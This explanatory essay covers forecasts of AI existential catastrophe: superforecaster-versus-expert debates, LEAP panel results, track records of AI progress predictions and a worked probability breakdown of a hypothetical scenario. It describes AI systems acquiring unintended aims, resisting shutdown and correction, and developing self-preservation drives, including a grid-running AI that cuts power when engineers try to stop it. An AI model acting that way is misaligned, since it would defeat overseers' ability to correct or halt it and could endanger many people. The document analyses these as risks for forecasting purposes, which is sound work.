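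Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or the world economy tiny for at least a million years. This definition is narrower than Carlsmith's because it does not count a future in which billions of people live permanently under the control of machines.

| | Median before | Median after | Range after |
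|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. They read, argued on a forum and met opponents in video calls. Six of the concerned group lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six attributed this to how governments and the public had begun to react to AI, so some of the small convergence between the groups came from outside events.

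The participants and organisers also thought up about 250 possible "cruxes", events that might happen by 2030 and would change people's estimates. They made quick forecasts on 33 of them and longer ones on four. For each event, people gave its probability and their estimate of catastrophe if it happened. The organisers then worked out the estimate if it didn't happen, using the rule

P(catastrophe) = P(event) × P(catastrophe given event) + P(no event) × P(catastrophe given no event)

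The medians for four of the events were:

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: catastrophe if yes / if no | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: catastrophe if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% / 0.10% | 25% | 25% / 22.8% |
| Major powers are at war for a year | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% |
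| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1% / 0.02% | 30% | 28% / 16.7% |
| AI solves novel maths problems | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% | 10% | 20% / 23.8% |

The first event was among the best at reducing disagreement between the groups. A positive result would make the median sceptic ten times as worried. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the result would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Some concerned participants thought a positive result would make the world safer, because people would have caught the danger in a test and governments would respond.

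In the maths row, the sceptics thought the event more likely than the concerned group did. AI has since solved hundreds of open problems, so the sceptics were closer on that question, but neither group had expected the answer to change their forecasts of catastrophe much.

### Why the estimates barely moved

Misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked each side for the other's best arguments, the answers mostly matched what the other side had written. The two groups also agreed about much of the future. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Sceptics put the chance of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. But they differed on timing.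 The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

Arithmetic also limits how much a sceptic can expect to change their mind by 2030. Someone who now puts the probability at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of raising it to 1%, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. Only a very surprising event would change that person's mind, and they already consider such events rare.

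The groups also trusted different kinds of argument. Sceptics pointed to the many things that would have to go wrong for everyone to die, and doubted long theoretical chains, while the concerned group pointed to the many things that would have to go right for people to survive. Asked to summarise the sceptics' case, one concerned participant wrote that a story of how catastrophe could happen is "not a good basis for a probabilistic forecast". Another listed the lack of a concrete story about everybody dying. A forecaster can't satisfy someone who makes both complaints, because any story offered to meet the second is open to the first. One sceptic, under the alias Blake, suspected that worried people found terrible futures easier to imagine than harmless ones, which is the availability argument applied to experts.

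In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, readers debated the two groups' trust in long arguments. One suggested that the concerned group needed longer arguments because it was predicting a break with history, whereas a sceptic could point out that nothing like it had happened before. Another replied that this was probably right but no defence, because an argument that fails to persuade people chosen for their good predictions is nowhere near good enough. That is a fair point, but superforecasters earned their reputations on questions that usually closed within two years, so their record is much weaker evidence of their accuracy about 2100.

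Scholars who argue about other subjects don't often convert each other either. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants in such projects reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave answers the researchers classed as complicated. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the AI project in a journal in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

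### The institute's forecasts in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel, LEAP, made up of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's May and June forecasts on a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Experts gave separate estimates for a world where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and one where it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

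| AI catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

To get one number, a reader has to estimate how likely each world is. Someone who thought the two equally likely, and ignored everything in between, would get 6% by 2100. That figure includes disasters that kill a tenth of humanity, which could leave billions alive, so it can't be compared with the sceptics' 0.12% in 2023.

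The panel also considered a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster put this at 70%, the median expert at 62% and the median member of the public at 35%. So people who think extinction is very unlikely can still think serious harm is likely, and calling them sceptics of "AI risk" hides this.

Superforecasters have changed their minds more than experts have. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from mid-2025 and spring 2026 on a ten-point scale of how much AI will matter by 2040. The average superforecaster's answer rose by 0.39 points and the average expert's by 0.20. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if that happens, gave 2050 as the likely year. AGI here meant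 AI that beats a professional at the 90th percentile on most tasks in every non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

Experts expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours on METR's software tasks by the end of 2026, but it had nearly done so before the survey closed. On 8 May, with three days of the survey left, METR reported a time horizon of 3.1 hours.

### Experts who picture a tool and experts who picture an agent

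Some disagreements start before anyone estimates a probability. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, the 2025 survey that gave experts passages to read, also asked 111 of them about their general views. Their answers fell into two clusters. Experts in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think that people could always turn it off and that the risk of catastrophe was overstated. Those in the other saw future AI as an agent that would develop its own drives.

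The survey also tested whether respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" (the tendency of machines with different goals to seek the same means). For example, an AI told to cure a disease and one told to win at chess could both benefit from more computers, and neither could finish if someone switched it off.

In the paper's detailed results, 21% of the experts knew the term well or fairly well, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and the rest knew a little. The abstract instead describes the 21% as the share who had heard of the term. More experts agreed with the idea than knew the term well or fairly well, since 51% expected drives for self-preservation and control to emerge in advanced AI.

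Experts who knew the term were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The correlation also doesn't show that ignorance causes doubt, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Only about a tenth of the people invited took part, and roughly ten of the participants were safety researchers.

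The passages had little effect. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the increase could have been due to chance, and Aschenbrenner's vivid scenario drew much the same response as the *WIRED* article. One expert dismissed a passage as "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another said the top misconception was that AGI would become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies". Each of these is one person's answer, but both experts were objecting to a plot, and the tool-or-agent question would remain even without such stories.

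### Whose forecasts of AI progress came closest

People can already check short-term forecasts. In October 2026, Todd compared predictions from the previous 18 months with what happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders had been a little too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

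Todd's own forecasts were among the misses. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard maths problems, and 97% in 2030. AI scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In December 2024, the median forecast from over a thousand AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open maths problem, of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize, in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026. Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, had predicted such progress in July 2025, and Gary Marcus had called the forecast "pure fantasy".

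The research group Epoch AI worked with the AI Futures Project and the website AI Digest to score an earlier set of predictions that 421 people had made for the end of 2025.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding test | 88% | 80.9% |
| Score on professional cybersecurity tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Score on simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Score on FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
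| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters predicted AI systems' scores on ability tests fairly well, but they expected only half the actual revenue and three times the actual public concern. They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high. OpenAI did raise it, but a single event can't show that 30% was too low.

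The 421 forecasters were not a typical group. AI Digest had recruited most of them through its newsletter and social media. Half of the group expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Doubters accuse people like these of watching too many films. But those who expected such machines by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected them later, so accuracy over one year could not show which side was right about the longer term.

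These results count against treating "sounds like science fiction" as a reason to expect slow progress. Researchers who thought great mathematical discoveries by AI were decades away saw them arrive within two years, and a reader who had dismissed them as fantastic would have done no better. But a forecast that sounds strange can still be wrong. *AI 2027* predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred, by its authors' own grading, and most forecasters were correct that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or the size of the economy. Todd also traces many of the wrong forecasts to the same mistake, doubting that the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so a dozen misses may be evidence of only one error. None of these questions tested whether a powerful AI would turn on people.

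### A scenario taken apart

To see how a reader might test such a claim, suppose a magazine prints this story. In March 2034, a company called Northwind puts its new AI in charge of a country's electricity. The AI has picked up aims nobody intended. When engineers try to shut it down, it cuts the power for months and sends robot soldiers against the survivors, and two million people die.

The reader first chooses an outcome, such as AI playing a decisive part in killing at least a million people before 2041. The reader then lists the story's claims and drops any that could be false without ruling out the outcome. The company's name and the month are dropped, and so are the robots, because months without electricity could kill a million people even without them. Four claims remain, and the reader gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

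| Claim | Probability | An observation that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes able to run a power grid, or something as vital, without human staff | 60% | Lower if AI keeps making serious errors in long trials |
| Operators let it do so | 90% | Lower if large countries enforce a law requiring human operators |
| An AI in that position pursues unintended aims and resists correction | 20% | Higher if evaluators repeatedly catch advanced systems doing this in realistic tests |
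| People fail to stop it before a million die | 30% | Lower if operators regularly cut off the AI and restore power by hand in drills |

The first route then has a probability of

0.6 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.0324, or about 3.2%

Suppose the reader had kept the robot soldiers, and thought there was a 5% chance that the AI would use them if everything else happened. The product would have been

0.0324 × 0.05 = 0.0016, or about 0.16%

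That estimate is fair for the magazine's plot but poor for the danger. If robot soldiers turned out to be impossible, the probability of the first route would fall by at most 0.16 percentage points, to about 3.1%. A reader who finds the robots absurd therefore has a reason to reject only that part of the scenario.

The outcome can also come about in other ways. Terrorists might use AI to design a disease, and the reader puts this at 2%, to be raised if tests show that AI gives beginners much more help in making one. If the two routes are independent, the total is

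1 − (1 − 0.0324) × (1 − 0.02) = 0.052, or about 5.2%

The two routes probably aren't quite independent, since both become more likely if AI improves quickly. But this hardly affects the total, which must lie between 3.2%, if the second route occurs only alongside the first, and 5.2%, if the two never occur together.

Suppose evaluators catch several advanced systems resisting correction. The likelihood ratio of that evidence determines how far the third number should move. If the third number doubles to 40%, the probability of the first route rises to 6.5%. But the same news may frighten operators into keeping human staff, as some of the concerned participants expected in 2023. If that also lowers the second number from 90% to 60%, the probability of the first route is only 4.3%.

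A reassuring story deserves the same treatment. One example is "A war cuts off the supply of chips in 2029, so AI never learns to run a power grid." AI could fall short without a war, so the relevant figure is the probability that it falls short for any reason, which is 40% in this example.

### Testing a policy against a scenario

Scenarios can also show what a policy would have to do. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* challenges anyone with a plan for advanced AI to write a plausible scenario in which the plan makes the world better. If they can't, something is probably wrong with the plan, but passing this first test isn't enough to justify adopting it.

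One of its examples is retraining people who lose their jobs to AI. Retraining worked when earlier machines replaced workers, but in a scenario where AI can do all office work, the writer has to say which jobs the retrained workers move to and how long it takes before AI can do those as well. The project also found a gap in its own next scenario, in which it wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause. Much of the technology for checking compliance did not exist, so the project added a crash programme to develop it.

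In the power grid example, a law requiring regular drills would make the fourth claim less likely. If it cut that claim's probability from 30% to 15%, the probability of the first route would fall to 1.6% and the total to 3.6%, but the risk from terrorists would not change.

The method involves checking whether every government and company in the scenario is acting in its own interest. A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that leaders often act on a whim, citing President Trump's tariffs. Someone accepted this in reply but said a plan that relies on people acting against their interests should at least explain why they would. Another reader complained that scenario writers assume, without saying so, that somebody has the authority to order a pause and enforce it. This is a good objection, though writers could mostly meet it by applying the method more thoroughly.

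A third reader asked whom the project was trying to reach, since the few mainstream magazines that covered AI risk tended to ridicule it. Kokotajlo answered that the first priority was being correct, the second was explaining the ideas clearly, and the third was perhaps targeting powerful groups. He thought critics would find it harder to dismiss AGI risk as science fiction now that the largest technology companies say they will build superintelligence and leading scientists warn that it could kill everyone. Those statements may well make the subject sound less like fiction, but companies also have commercial reasons to promise superintelligence, and an argument with a missing step is still incomplete even if prestigious companies or scientists support its conclusion.

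The project acknowledges two drawbacks of scenarios. A scenario does not mark which events its writers are sure of, and writing one can make its events seem more likely to them, as imagining an election result did for Carroll's students. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends trying each policy in several different futures as a precaution. The UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* takes this approach and leaves out new government measures so that officials can add their own and see what changes.

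### Invented precision and missing routes

The 5.2% looks more exact than it is. A cautious reader might give the four claims 40%, 80%, 10% and 15%, and a more worried one 80%, 95%, 40% and 50%. The probability of the first route is then 0.5% for the cautious reader and 15% for the worried one, and the arithmetic doesn't show which of them is right.

Real forecasters' numbers can be just as unstable. In 2023 the concerned group estimated the chance of existential catastrophe if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. Their median was 37% in the ten-minute version of the question and 17% in the longer version, which was lower than their estimate if the deaths never happened. The wording may have differed a little, and a median of eleven people is unreliable, but anyone who had seen only one version would have misjudged how firm the group's view was.

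Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that a single probability hides how much of it rests on ignorance. Lohn imagines a die with only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, but up to four could. Similarly, a forecaster who says 25% may have strong evidence both for and against the outcome, or may be guessing with almost none. Lohn suggests also asking how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against. A policymaker could then decide whether to act on the estimate or fund more research first, though sometimes a decision can't wait and a rough number has to do.

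Readers can misunderstand what a forecast measures, even when the number is precise. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct *Introducing LEAP* after readers noticed that it had presented predictions of how panellists would later judge AI progress as if they were probabilities of the progress itself. In spring 2026, the panel also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. This didn't count because Anthropic had already released them.

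Missing routes are harder to correct than vague questions. The reader in the example thought of a rogue AI and a disease. If the unlisted routes add an independent 4%, the total is about 9% instead of 5.2%. A stranger asked to suggest routes before seeing the list may think of a few more, but no one can check a probability for routes nobody has imagined.
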